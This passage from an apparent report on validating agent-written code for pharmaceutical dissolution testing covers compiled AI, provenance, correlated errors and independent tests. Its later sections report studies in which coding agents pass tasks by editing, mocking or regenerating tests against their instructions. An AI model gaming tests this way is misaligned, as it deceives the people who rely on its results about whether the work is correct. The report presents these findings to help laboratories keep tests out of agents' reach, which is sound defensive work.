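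- **Dependencies and execution environment.** Python 2 rounds 84.5 to 85, while Python 3 rounds it to 84. If the script first rounds to whole percentages, a tablet at 84.5% meets the S1 limit for Q = 80% in one version of the language and misses it in the other.
- **External services.** If the script looks up Q in a company database, the verdict depends on what the database contains that day. The record of each run should include the value of Q and the version of the entry.
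- **Random seed.** The dissolution script needs no random numbers. An agent might still add some, for instance to estimate the uncertainty of an average by resampling, and the laboratory would then have to fix the seed or remove the step.

Even if all this is in order, the numbers in the file may no longer mean what they meant during validation. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes software that stores data-analysis programs written by a model and runs them on new data without the model. Before each run, the software checks that the columns the program needs are present, so a renamed column stops the run. But if a cost column switches to thousands of dollars, the program runs and returns a plausible but wrong result.

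A similar error could release a bad batch of tablets. Suppose an update makes the instrument export milligrams instead of percentages. If a 200 mg tablet releases only 70% of its drug, the file shows 140. A script that reads this as 140% passes the tablet at S1, since the acceptance table has no upper limit. The script should read the unit from the file and stop if it isn't the expected one. Pawlak and colleagues recommend such explicit checks, although they accept that the checks will miss some changes of meaning.

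### The Compiled AI experiments

The April 2026 study by Trooskens and colleagues measured several effects of freezing. By "compiled AI" they mean that a model writes the code for a workflow once, static code then controls every run, and any later model calls are bounded. A user describes the workflow in a structured file. The model writes a short function of 20 to 50 lines, which the system inserts into a template that developers have already tested. The assembled program then has to pass four validation stages:

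1. **Security.** Analysis tools search the code for known weaknesses, such as openings for injected commands or exposed passwords.
2. **Syntax.** Other tools check that the code parses, that its data types fit together and that it follows style rules.
3. **Execution.** The system runs the program on test inputs in an isolated environment and checks that it finishes, handles errors and returns output with the right structure.
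4. **Accuracy.** The system compares the outputs with a "golden" set of known right answers.

If the program fails a stage, the system has the model write the function again, with the error message added to the prompt.

The first experiment used 400 tasks from a public benchmark in which the software has to pick the right function for a request and fill in its parameters. The compiled programs completed 384 of them (96%). Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, the units of text that model vendors charge for, and later runs took none. Calling the model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so compiling uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions, provided that the same program can serve them all. The compiled code was 100% reproducible, as expected of code that runs without a model, compared with the 95% mentioned above for direct calls.

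The second experiment used 5,680 invoices with poor scans and layouts from hundreds of vendors. Programs made only of text-matching rules extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, and did worst on currency amounts (9.2%) and customer names (10.1%). When the compiled code instead made bounded calls to a model, accuracy rose to 80.0%, the same as for a model that read the invoices directly, without compiled code. The compiled version was faster and did better on the individual lines of an invoice (80.4% against 74.5%), but fixing the prompt and the format did not make the model read the key fields more accurately.

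The rules did poorly largely because the invoices varied so much. Pawlak and colleagues describe a system for bank statements in which a model writes one program for each bank and document type. Each program then processes later statements with the same layout without a model. They publish no accuracy figures, so the two systems can't be compared directly. Still, if a laboratory's instrument exports a single file format, its files are much more like the bank statements than the invoices.

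Trooskens and colleagues tested the code-safety check on 20 programs with known vulnerabilities and 20 harmless ones. It raised no false alarms but missed five of the vulnerable programs, a recall of 75%. The generated code had an average cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, of 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people. More paths mean more code to review and more test cases, so a laboratory could reasonably reject a correct script and ask for a simpler one.

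### What "100% deployed reliability" rests on

Trooskens and colleagues also report "100% deployed reliability" for the function-calling tasks. The figure comes from a simulated ablation, which estimates what happens with and without parts of the validation, and not from programs in use at a company. It also depends on the accuracy stage, which compared each program's output with the benchmark's reference answer and blocked the 16 programs that were wrong. The remaining 384 count as 100% reliable because every program with a wrong answer had already been removed.

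A drug maker has no reference answers for next month's batches. It can prepare test cases with known verdicts, but passing them is evidence that the script works only to the extent that the cases represent the batches it will later be used on. If the test set were fifty routine batches that all passed at S1 or S2, a script could get every verdict right even if its S3 rule did not work at all.

The experiment is better evidence about the other stages. All the programs passed the syntax and execution stages at the first attempt, including the 16 (about one in 25) that gave wrong answers. A laboratory that accepted an agent's script because it ran without errors on a few files would be relying on checks that caught none of these wrong answers.

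### Compiling written workflows into programs

Most laboratories already have a written procedure for judging dissolution tests, so an agent could translate that text into a program. Someone then has to show that the program matches the text. Researchers built several such translators in 2026, and their methods for checking this match differ widely.

Running the program is the simplest check. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had a model compile instructions without having seen an agent carry them out. In 10 of 84 tasks a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error, and in another 32 a program failed visibly. In their revised method, an agent completes the task once, a model compiles the record of that run, and the system replays the resulting program in a fresh environment before storing it. The replay catches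 programs that crash, run out of time or leave out a declared output, but a wrong verdict in the right format could still get through.

Xu and colleagues compare the program with the meaning of the source text. Their compiler breaks a workflow into steps that declare which data they read and write. It first checks mechanically that everything a step reads is available on every path leading to it. Next, a model compares each piece of the workflow with its part of the source text and checks that the pieces join correctly. In a dry run, models then work through invented cases twice, once with the source text and once with the compiled workflow, and the compiler looks for differences. In one example, the text required a referral from a qualifying source, but the compiled workflow checked only for a referral. An invented case with a referral from a non-qualifying person exposed the error.

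These checks helped. On the 25 patient referrals, the complete compiler reached 88%, and a version without the model comparison and the dry runs reached 72%. But every comparison relies on a model to interpret the source text. If the text is ambiguous and the models misread it the same way each time, their results agree and the comparison misses the error.

Dantanarayana and colleagues built a compiler that links each requirement to the passage it came from. A model extracts the requirements and marks them as required, optional or prohibited, and a model critic then looks for omissions. The compiler checks the resulting plan for consistency, then generates the code by fixed rules, without a model. With the best compiling model, all four models that later ran the programs met 100% of the requirements, as judged by GPT-5 against reference lists that experts had reviewed. A laboratory could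 use these source links in the matrix that traces each test to a requirement. However, Dantanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the source still depends on judgement, which consistency checks cannot replace.

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty by starting from rules that were already machine-readable. Their compiler contains no model. They proved, by induction over the structure of the rules, that a compiled program reaches the requested action exactly when the rules allow it. They also checked that all 830 generated programs load and that every call in them has a valid target. They did not evaluate the compiler on ordinary written text.

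The proof assumes that whatever executes the program follows it and reports the evidence correctly. In this system a language model executes the program, and results varied widely between models. On 125 banking tasks, one model improved from 70.4% with the original text to 92.8% when the runtime showed it the compiled program one part at a time. With the same programs and runtime, GPT-4o-mini fell from 60.8% to 48.8%.

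A model normally takes part in the runs of all four systems, so compiling a workflow does not by itself freeze it. The compiled referral workflow of Xu and colleagues got about 88% of cases right in a single run, but only about 72% right in every one of ten runs, compared with 16% for the text.

For the dissolution test, the approach of Yu and colleagues looks the most promising. The acceptance table is almost machine-readable, and a programmer can write it as a handful of numerical rules. Translation errors are more likely in the parts of the procedure outside the table, such as what to do about a missing value. Writing the specification first would also help. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) builds callable skills from records of earlier agent runs, specifies each skill before generating any code, and discards those that keep failing their tests.

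### The dissolution script, with and without analysts' notes

The dissolution script is plain code and meets the conditions for freezing. It needs only a reader for the result files and a lookup for Q, and it returns one of three verdicts. A numerical rule selects each branch of the acceptance table. The remaining branches handle faulty inputs, such as a file with seven units, and the laboratory can require the script to stop in those cases. Once the laboratory has fixed the environment and the source of each input, it can validate the script as a single version.

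The variant that also reads the analysts' remarks has a structured output and labels each remark "relevant" or "not relevant", but nobody can write a complete rule for choosing the label. A script that searched for the word "late" would catch "vessel 4 sampled two minutes late", but in a 30-minute test it would miss "V4 pulled at 32 min" and wrongly stop for "no late samples". If a model labels the remarks instead, the variant becomes code with a bounded model call, which the draft of Annex 22 excludes from critical steps.

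Trooskens and colleagues give a close parallel from health insurance. A model reads a patient's chart and fills in four fields, and fixed rules then approve or refuse a drug. If the blood-sugar value is outside a plausible range, the program sends the case to a person. But another field records, as yes or no, whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, and a "yes" is enough for approval. A range check cannot detect a mistaken "yes". Similarly, the dissolution script could reject a label of "maybe", but it would accept a mistaken "not relevant" and let the verdict stand.

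The laboratory can avoid using the model by having the script withhold its verdict and send the file to an analyst whenever the remarks field contains any text. This rule is plain code, and it catches every remark in the field. If five of the forty weekly tests have a remark, an analyst has to read five short notes a week. If nearly every file has one, the rule saves little work, and the laboratory should first give routine entries, such as the water temperature, their own fields, so that analysts use the remarks field only for unusual events.

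## Accounting for an author that is a model

If an analyst had written the dissolution script, the laboratory could defend it with more than test results. The analyst would have a training record, would have followed the company's procedure for writing software, and could tell an inspector why the script stops when a value is missing. If the laboratory had bought the program, it could audit the vendor and perhaps reuse some of the vendor's tests. When a model writes the script, only some of this support is available, and the company has to supply the rest.

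### What a company normally gets from the author

A laboratory that reviews and tests the script itself does not rely on the model developer's validation work, so auditing the developer would add little. The laboratory should still briefly assess the service to find out whether customers can request an exact model version, whether the developer may change the model behind an unchanged name, and what happens to confidential specifications that staff put into prompts. Under the European Commission's draft of Annex 11, contracts with service providers should cover some of the same points, including how the provider releases new versions and whether the customer can test them first.

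The harness and the company's instructions largely determine an agent's development process, so the company has to write that process down, much as it would for a contractor. It can set coding rules, list the libraries the agent may use, and specify the checks that run on each draft. It can also limit how much the agent writes. Trooskens and colleagues, for example, took database access and similar routine parts from a library of existing modules.

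Training records have no real equivalent for a model, since a benchmark score gives its average performance on other tasks. The Commission's draft requires all parties involved with a system to have suitable training, qualifications and experience. Here that means the person who instructs the agent and the person who reviews its code. The reviewer must be able to read Python and understand the three-stage test, which in a small laboratory may take two people working together.

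A model can explain any code on request, and the explanation is often useful to a reviewer. But the model has no memory of writing the script, so its explanation comes from a new reading of the file. The model that wrote the script may also be unavailable by the time an inspector asks about it. A company that relies on a vendor's work can call the vendor for help during an inspection. It has nobody to call about a script that an agent wrote in-house, so at least one employee has to understand every branch.

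### What to record about the author

Draft Annexes 11 and 22 do not mention code written by models, so the list below is a proposal. It covers what an investigator would want to know if the script turned out to be wrong.

| Item | What to keep for the dissolution script | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier and settings; a product name is too vague | Finds other procedures that the same model wrote |
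| Prompt | Every request, including later corrections | Shows whether an error began in the request or in the code |
| Context | The files the agent read, with their versions, such as the test procedure and a sample result file | Reveals an outdated or ambiguous source text |
| Tools | The harness, the libraries and any access to the internet | Shows what else could have influenced the code |
| Generated tests | The agent's own tests and their results, labelled as such | Keeps them apart from the validation tests |
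| Human edits | The differences between the agent's last draft and the frozen file, with names and reasons | Shows who is responsible for each changed line |

When a script turns out to be faulty, this record helps the laboratory work out which other scripts may share the fault. Suppose someone notices after two years that the script counts only the newest twelve tablets at S3. If the agent worked from a badly written summary of the acceptance table, every script based on that summary is suspect. If the source text was clear, other scripts by the same model are suspect instead. Without the record, the laboratory would have to review everything its agents had ever written. The record won't let the laboratory generate the same script again, because the same prompt can produce different code on another day, but this matters little because the laboratory has kept the file itself. Most harnesses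 can log these items automatically, so keeping the record takes little effort.

Labelling the agent's tests matters because people can easily mistake them for validation evidence. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, recommend treating such tests only as development material. In their experiment, the agent's programs were correct, but its tests would have missed faults that someone might introduce later.

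### Qualifying a code generator or verifying its output

Aviation has dealt with programs that write programs for much longer than the drug industry. Developers of airborne software generally follow the standard DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts as one way to show compliance, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. Neither binds drug makers, but they set out the choice clearly.

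A code generator can put errors into the software it produces. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), a company has to qualify such a tool before relying on its output, unless it fully verifies that output.

Qualification, which means showing that the generator itself is dependable, is demanding. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that the required level depends on how a tool error could affect the development of the software. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says that qualification at the strictest levels takes nearly as much effort as the most critical flight software. Once the generator is qualified, developers can test the design it works from and check the generated code less, or not at all. FAS, a forum that answers industry's questions about these standards, adds that at the four strictest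 of the five levels, the company may also have to qualify the tools it used to build the generator if it does not verify their output.

A general language model is a poor candidate for qualification. A conventional generator has a specification that defines which code each input should produce, so testers can check the generator against it. No such specification covers every request that a laboratory might type in English. The model is also built by training software from training data, and the result is billions of numbers that no one can verify line by line. The developer may replace the model before a customer has finished qualifying it. Verifying the code it writes, by contrast, means reading and testing about a hundred lines.

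European rules would add another obstacle, because the draft of Annex 22 from PIC/S excludes language models from critical applications. A company that stopped checking the code because it trusted the model would make the model's work critical again.

The case for qualification is stronger if the task is narrow and the model stays fixed. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares and Herbold, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on a company-specific task, editing movement routines for industrial robots. The model was right about 99% of the time when it only had to change an argument, and 77% to 83% of the time when it had to reverse a whole routine. It is old now, and a current model would very likely do better. But the study checked the outputs with a rule-based program, and a company that has such a checker for every task has little reason to qualify the model.

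Someone who wanted to qualify a model would first have to fix the model version and define a closed class of requests. They would then have to show that the model's error rate on those requests is low enough for critical use. By the calculation given earlier for agent runs, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one script in a thousand is wrong takes about three thousand scripts, all verified and all correct. A laboratory with a library of 200 scripts would do fifteen times as much verification as it hoped to avoid. Qualification therefore doesn't make sense for a single laboratory, but it may eventually make sense for a vendor that sells one fixed model to hundreds of laboratories and can spread the expense across them.

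### How model-written code compares with human code

Even a company that verifies every script benefits from knowing which defects AI-written code tends to have. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made the largest comparison so far of human-written and AI-written code. They collected functions from more than 34,000 open-source repositories and had three AI assistants write each function again from its programmer's short description. This gave 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. They then checked both versions with static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code.

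The models' functions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones. Their typical defects were simple and repetitive, such as unused parameters, while human code had more of the problems that build up in old projects. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more of the severe findings, mostly memory-handling errors. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), covered only Python and Java and so could not show this reversal.

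The three assistants belong to an earlier generation, so their results are best treated as historical. Improta and colleagues also ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The analysers found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. The tasks came from a set chosen for being prone to such problems, so these are not general defect rates. An analyser can also flag code that works, such as a dissolution script that gives the right verdicts but has an unused parameter.

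Studies that run the code report more favourable results. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, each with ten written requirements, five times. All fifteen programs passed tests hidden from the agent. This is encouraging, but even if the runs were fully independent, fifteen successes would be compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. In the Compiled AI experiment, which used the older Claude Opus 4.5, one program in 25 gave a wrong answer.

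Model-written code is not consistently more or less complex than human code. The Compiled AI programs were about three times as complex as human code, while the functions in the large comparison were half as complex. The tasks were very different, and the models in the large comparison worked only from a description, while the human functions had evolved in real projects. Some of the lines missing from the models' versions probably handled special cases that the description left out.

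That warning is useful for the reviewer of the dissolution script. A tidy file may be short because it lacks a check for a seventh unit or an unexpected column. Reviewers are used to looking for mistakes in the code that is present, so here they also need a list of what the script should contain. The security findings matter less for a script that only reads local files, but if the script looks up Q by inserting a product code into a database query, the reviewer should check that a malformed product code can't alter the query.

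### One misunderstanding across a whole library

A company that has one agent write forty procedures has, in a sense, a single author for all of them. One coding habit can therefore affect many procedures, with consequences that range from inconvenient to dangerous. Suppose the laboratory's rule is to round halves up, but every script uses Python 3's built-in rounding function, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit. In the dissolution script, a tablet at 84.5% then rounds to 84% and misses the S1 limit, so the laboratory tests six more tablets unnecessarily. In a script for impurities with a limit of 0.2%, a result of 0.25% rounds to 0.2% and the batch passes, when the laboratory's rule would round it to 0.3% and fail the batch.

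Having a second author write the same program and comparing the results might catch such errors. This is the idea behind N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote. The calculation behind it assumes that the versions fail independently, so two versions that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 should both fail together on only 1 in a million.

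Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and all 27 then ran on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs.

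About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, programmers who had to decide whether three points lie on a line forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson thought that people who had never met made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because the specification was at fault.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents. The agents used 23 models, five harnesses and three programming languages, though not in every combination, and 48 of the 69 programs they wrote passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs shared one geometrical error. They computed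 the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller. Changing the language or the vendor often made no difference. There were 158 pairs of programs from different harnesses in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much programs' test failures overlap, using 224 programming problems and twelve models, most of them small or old. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures, so programs that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests should share about one. The actual overlap was well above this. It was larger for programs from the same model, and largest on extreme inputs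 such as values at a permitted limit. Most of the difficulties in a dissolution script occur at such limits. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independence would have given. With five programs from one model, the vote achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company agree more often on wrong answers, and that accurate models do too, so better models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among all fifteen models did worse than the best one alone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two providers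 confidently gave the same wrong answers to science questions, though it compared only 46 questions. These are multiple-choice tests, where a plausible wrong option makes agreement more likely, so the percentages don't apply to code.

A second model is still worth using. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, groups of three programs that decided by vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. If two independently written dissolution scripts give different results for a batch, the laboratory learns with little effort that at least one is wrong. It learns much less from matching results, because both scripts may contain the same error. In the rounding example, a second model would probably use the same built-in function.

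The better protection is to settle shared conventions once. The laboratory can have people write and approve the rules for rounding, missing values and units, put them in one small module, and require every script to use it. An error in that module would still affect every script, but reviewers would have only one place to look for it. When a defect turns up in a script, the laboratory should search the whole library for the same construction, starting with procedures that share a model version or a source document. Stored code is easy to search, and this use alone justifies the effort of keeping the provenance record.

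### Whether authorship matters once the tests pass

A software engineer might object to all of this. Code does what it does, whoever wrote it, and if it passes its tests the author's identity is of no interest. There is a good deal of truth in this, and a short calculation shows how much. Let *d* be the probability that a new script contains a defect, and *m* the probability that the tests miss it. If correct scripts always pass, the probability that a script which has passed is still defective is

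*dm* / (*dm* + 1 − *d*).

With *d* = 4%, the rate in the Compiled AI experiment, and tests that miss one defect in five, a script that passes has a 0.8% chance of being wrong. For a less reliable author with *d* = 20%, the chance is 4.8%, about six times as high, even though the script passed the same tests.

The engineer is right where *m* is practically zero. If the dissolution script looks up Q for sixty products, the laboratory can test all sixty entries, and then it doesn't matter who wrote them. The same is mostly true of code so short and plain that a competent reader can follow every path and compare it with the specification. The core of the dissolution script, which applies the acceptance table, is nearly that simple.

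Most testing only samples the possible inputs. All 48 agent-written programs in the repeated missile experiment had passed 200 random tests, and 21 of them later failed. A program that is wrong on 400 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Well-chosen tests at the limits are far more effective, but somebody has to know which limits matter. If the agent that made an error also chose the tests, or a second model with the same misreading did, *m* can be close to 1 for that error, and passing the tests is then almost no evidence that the program is free of it.

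So if a short script has had a thorough review and independent tests, whether a person or a model wrote it has little bearing on whether the laboratory should trust its verdicts. Knowing the author still helps reviewers decide what to look for and helps the laboratory find related errors later.

### Who signs for the code

A model can't hold responsibility for a script, so the signatures have to come from the company. The European Commission's draft allows others to prepare all or part of the validation documents, but the company stays fully accountable and must review the documents and authorise their use. In aviation, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* likewise makes the applicant responsible for doing the planned work and producing the evidence, whatever tools the applicant used. In the United States, the Purolea letter points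 to an authorised person in the quality unit.

Two signatures seem sensible for the dissolution script. A technical reviewer signs to confirm that the code matches the specification, and the quality unit signs to approve it for use in the laboratory. One person could sign for both only if they belong to the quality unit, read code well and had no part in instructing the agent, which is rare.

A reviewer's signature does not prove that the review was careful. In *Building Trust In AI For Computerized System Validation*, validation consultant Frank Henrichmann told O'Connell that reviewers tend to accept what a machine proposes, trust well-organized text more than they should, and tire when nearly everything they read is correct. Agent-written code is usually neat and correct, which makes it hard to review well. Henrichmann is not worried about checks that anyone can reproduce from a source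 document, such as whether each test refers to a requirement, but he wants more human effort where the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is adequate.

A laboratory could make the technical signature more meaningful by testing whether the reviewer understands the script. The reviewer receives several sets of results that nobody has yet run through the script, works out from the code alone which verdict it will return for each, writes the answers down, and only then runs it. This takes perhaps an hour. If the answers are wrong, the reviewer has not understood the script well enough to sign for it. A laboratory where nobody can do this could bring in someone who can, or have the agent write the script in a form its staff can follow, such as a spreadsheet with visible formulas.

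## Setting requirements and tests the agent cannot influence

A reviewer checks the dissolution script against its specification, and a tester checks the script's verdicts against the expected ones. These checks prove little if the agent wrote the specification or chose the expected verdicts. The laboratory therefore has to decide on both itself and keep them where the agent can't change them.

### What the requirement has to say

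The European Commission's draft of Annex 11 calls the system requirements the "very basis" of validation and requires them to describe what the company has automated and relies on. The PIC/S draft of Annex 22 goes further for trained models. It makes an expert in the process responsible for describing the intended use, including rare inputs as well as common ones, and requires the company to approve the description before acceptance testing begins. Neither requirement binds a laboratory that uses a plain script, but both are easy to adopt. For the dissolution script, the process expert is an analyst who knows the test well, even if that person can't program.

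A requirement for the script could have five parts.

| Part | Content for the dissolution script |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Judge immediate-release tablets against the three-stage table, for the products in the controlled list |
| Permitted inputs | One named result file with 6, 12 or 24 units, each as a percentage of the label amount with one decimal; Q from the controlled table |
| Expected outputs | Pass, test more units, or fail, together with the stage and the value of Q; a flag for any unit above a level that the expert sets |
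| Error behaviour | Stop without a verdict if a value is missing, the unit of measurement is wrong, the number of tablets is not 6, 12 or 24, or the remarks field contains text |
| Prohibited effects | No change to the result file or the product table, no network access, no files outside the output folder |

People tend to forget the last part because most tests look only at the output. A script might delete an empty line from the result file before reading it, altering raw data but still returning the right verdict. A tester can catch this by comparing the file before and after the run.

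It is better to approve the requirement before the agent writes any code than just before testing. Someone who writes it after seeing the finished script will easily slip into describing what the script does. The agent can still help at this stage by listing the cases that a draft leaves open, such as a tablet at exactly 84.5%, as long as the expert decides each one.

### Why tests cannot find a wrong requirement

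Under the general notices of the United States Pharmacopeia, laboratories should round only the final value, after all calculations. A requirement for the script to round each tablet's result to a whole percentage and then take the average would conflict with this rule, even though it sounds reasonable.

Rounding before averaging can change whether a batch passes at S2. With Q = 80%, six tablets at 79.5% and six at 79.4% average 79.45%, which rounds to 79%, so the laboratory has to test twelve more. If the script rounds first, it averages six values of 80% and six of 79% to get 79.5%, which rounds to 80%, and the batch passes.

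A tester who works from the requirement does the same calculation and writes down "pass" as the expected verdict, and the script returns "pass". Its output would also match the expected verdict in every further test of this kind, and the matrix linking tests to requirements would be complete.

To find such an error, somebody has to compare the verdicts with a source other than the requirement. A second analyst who hasn't read the requirement could work out some of the expected verdicts straight from the pharmacopeia. The laboratory could also run the script on old result files and compare its verdicts with those that analysts gave at the time. Each disagreement means there is a mistake in the script, the requirement or the analyst's work, and someone has to find out which. PIC/S similarly asks companies to verify the right answers in a test set by a very reliable process, for example by using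 several experts. It also wants a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how often its analysts get a verdict wrong.

Old files are useful mainly for finding gross misunderstandings, because even an archive of several thousand may not contain a batch that came out at exactly 79.45%.

### Who writes the tests and who holds the answers

Tests that an agent writes for its own script tend to repeat the script's mistakes. If the agent can also edit the laboratory's tests, it can make a failed test pass without correcting the script.

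Agents' tests can also be weak in less obvious ways. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of ag agents' commits that change tests add mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits that do. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a pretend product table that always returns Q = 80%. Mocks are a normal tool, but a test that uses this one doesn't check whether the script can look up Q in the real table.

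Section 6 of draft Annex 22 shows one way to keep tests independent. PIC/S would require companies to ensure that nobody uses test data to develop or train the AI model. If a company splits one pool of data into training and test data, the people who train the model must never have had access to the test data. The company would have to restrict access to the test data, log each access and change, keep no copies elsewhere, and record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. Staff who have seen the test data would stay out of training or, if the company is too small for that, work in a pair with a colleague who has not seen it. The software vendor Scilife calls requirements of this kind unusually specific for an EU GMP annex.

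PIC/S wrote section 6 for trained models, which can score well on their training examples by memorising them instead of learning the task. A script does not learn from data, but the agent that writes it revises the code until the tests pass, so the tests it can see influence the code much as training data influences a model. The resulting script may handle only the cases in those tests.

For the dissolution script, the laboratory could adopt most of section 6 with little effort. The agent gets a few example files with their verdicts, which it may read but not change. An analyst who is not instructing the agent writes the acceptance tests and stores them, with the expected verdicts, in a folder that the agent's account cannot open. If the script fails a test, the analyst tells the agent which requirement it missed and adds new cases for that requirement, because the agent may learn the old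 ones from the feedback. The laboratory logs how often it has used each test so that it can identify those the agent has had little chance to learn.

A model could suggest inputs for these tests, but PIC/S advises against using generative AI to produce test data or the right answers, and expects companies that do so to justify it fully. For a script this simple, an analyst can work out the verdicts with a calculator, so there is no good reason to let a model do it.

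The separation between the agent and its tests has to be technical as well as organisational. In *Beyond the Agent Harness*, Hua (2026) describes a one-person software pipeline with checks outside the agent's reach, but admits that the checks and the publication of results run on the same virtual machine under the same system user. In a laboratory, locking the test folder gives little protection if the agent runs under an administrator's account.

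### How often agents alter tests

The best-known measurements come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which changed a test in existing programming tasks so that it contradicted the written specification. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in large projects where one test had a wrong expected value, but only 2.9% in single-file exercises. In large projects where two tests contradicted each other, the Claude models of the time passed mostly by changing the tests.

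Those models are now old. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured rates between 1.7% and 21.7% on the single-file exercises for three Claude 5.5 models in November 2026, and none of them left an edited test behind. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), another test of this behaviour, found rates from 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model.

In ordinary work the problem seems much rarer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of them, as expected when the task asks for new tests. They never marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version passed its own tests while failing the original ones.

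An agent can weaken a test without intending to cheat. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes in which agents tried to make software faster. Agents changed a test file in 37% of them. Of those fixes, 25% modified existing test cases and 1% removed tests. Many of the modified files were golden files, which store a program's expected output, and the agents had regenerated them. If an agent generates the expected output from the new program, the comparison will succeed whatever the program does. In the dissolution laboratory, this would mean running the script and saving its verdicts as the correct answers.

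The high rates matter even to a laboratory whose own task is possible, because any mistake in its tests creates exactly the situation that Zhong and colleagues set up. If an analyst wrongly enters "test more units" as the expected verdict for a tablet at 84.5%, an agent that can see this test has to either violate the requirement or fail the test. If it adds a special case to the script, the test passes and nobody learns that the expected verdict was wrong.

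Zhong and colleagues also compared ways of limiting access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents then did worse on normal tasks because they had less information. Making the tests read-only restored normal performance and stopped agents from editing them, but some agents still fitted their code to the wrong test. Combining a few visible examples with hidden acceptance tests should give the advantages of both.

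### The Deterministic Envelope

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) describes the Deterministic Envelope, a general scheme for accepting agents' work in regulated software development. The agent starts from an approved state, such as a particular version of the code and the requirements. It may then take any route to a result, and the route may differ between runs. The result stays a draft until it passes an exit check. The developers fix the conditions of that check before the run, and the agent can't change them.

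The scheme needs a definition of when two results are equivalent. Let *y* be the agent's finished work and π(*y*) the list of its properties that matter to the company, such as its test results and the libraries it uses. Two results *y* and *y*′ are equivalent if π(*y*) = π(*y*′), even if their code looks quite different. The exit check accepts *y* exactly when π(*y*) satisfies all the conditions.

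In their example, an agent adds a check of international bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment service. The requirement is that the service rejects an invalid IBAN with a particular error code. The table lists the seven conditions, each with a possible counterpart for the dissolution script.

| IBAN example | Dissolution script |
|---|---|
| The service rejects invalid IBANs with the right error code | The script gives the expected verdict in every acceptance test |
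| All existing tests still pass | Tests of the laboratory's shared modules still pass |
| No new library from outside the approved list | Only Python's standard library and the laboratory's own modules |
| The interface to other programs stays the same | The inputs and the three verdicts stay as specified |
| No new warning of medium or higher severity from code analysis | The same, and no use of Python's built-in rounding function |
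| Changes only in the payments folder | Changes only in the script's own folder |
| The acceptance tests are unchanged | The acceptance tests and expected verdicts are unchanged |

Mandl and colleagues describe three runs. In the first, the agent writes the check itself and meets all seven conditions. In the second, it uses a library that is not on the approved list, so the exit check rejects the program even though it may work perfectly well. In the third, the agent writes code with a different structure that meets every condition and has the same relevant properties as the first run's code, so the two results are equivalent.

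Even a working program should be rejected if it uses an unapproved library, because nobody at the company has assessed the library's code and its next update could change the results. If an agent's dissolution script loaded a large statistics package to average twelve numbers, the laboratory would have to keep that package under control for as long as it used the script.

The company's requirement in this example also doesn't specify whether an IBAN in lowercase letters is valid, so one program may accept it, another may reject it, and both will pass the exit check. Mandl and colleagues point out this gap and advise letting an agent stop and ask for a review when a requirement is ambiguous. Measurements by Zhong and colleagues support this advice. When agents could flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's rate of passing tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though the option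 helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

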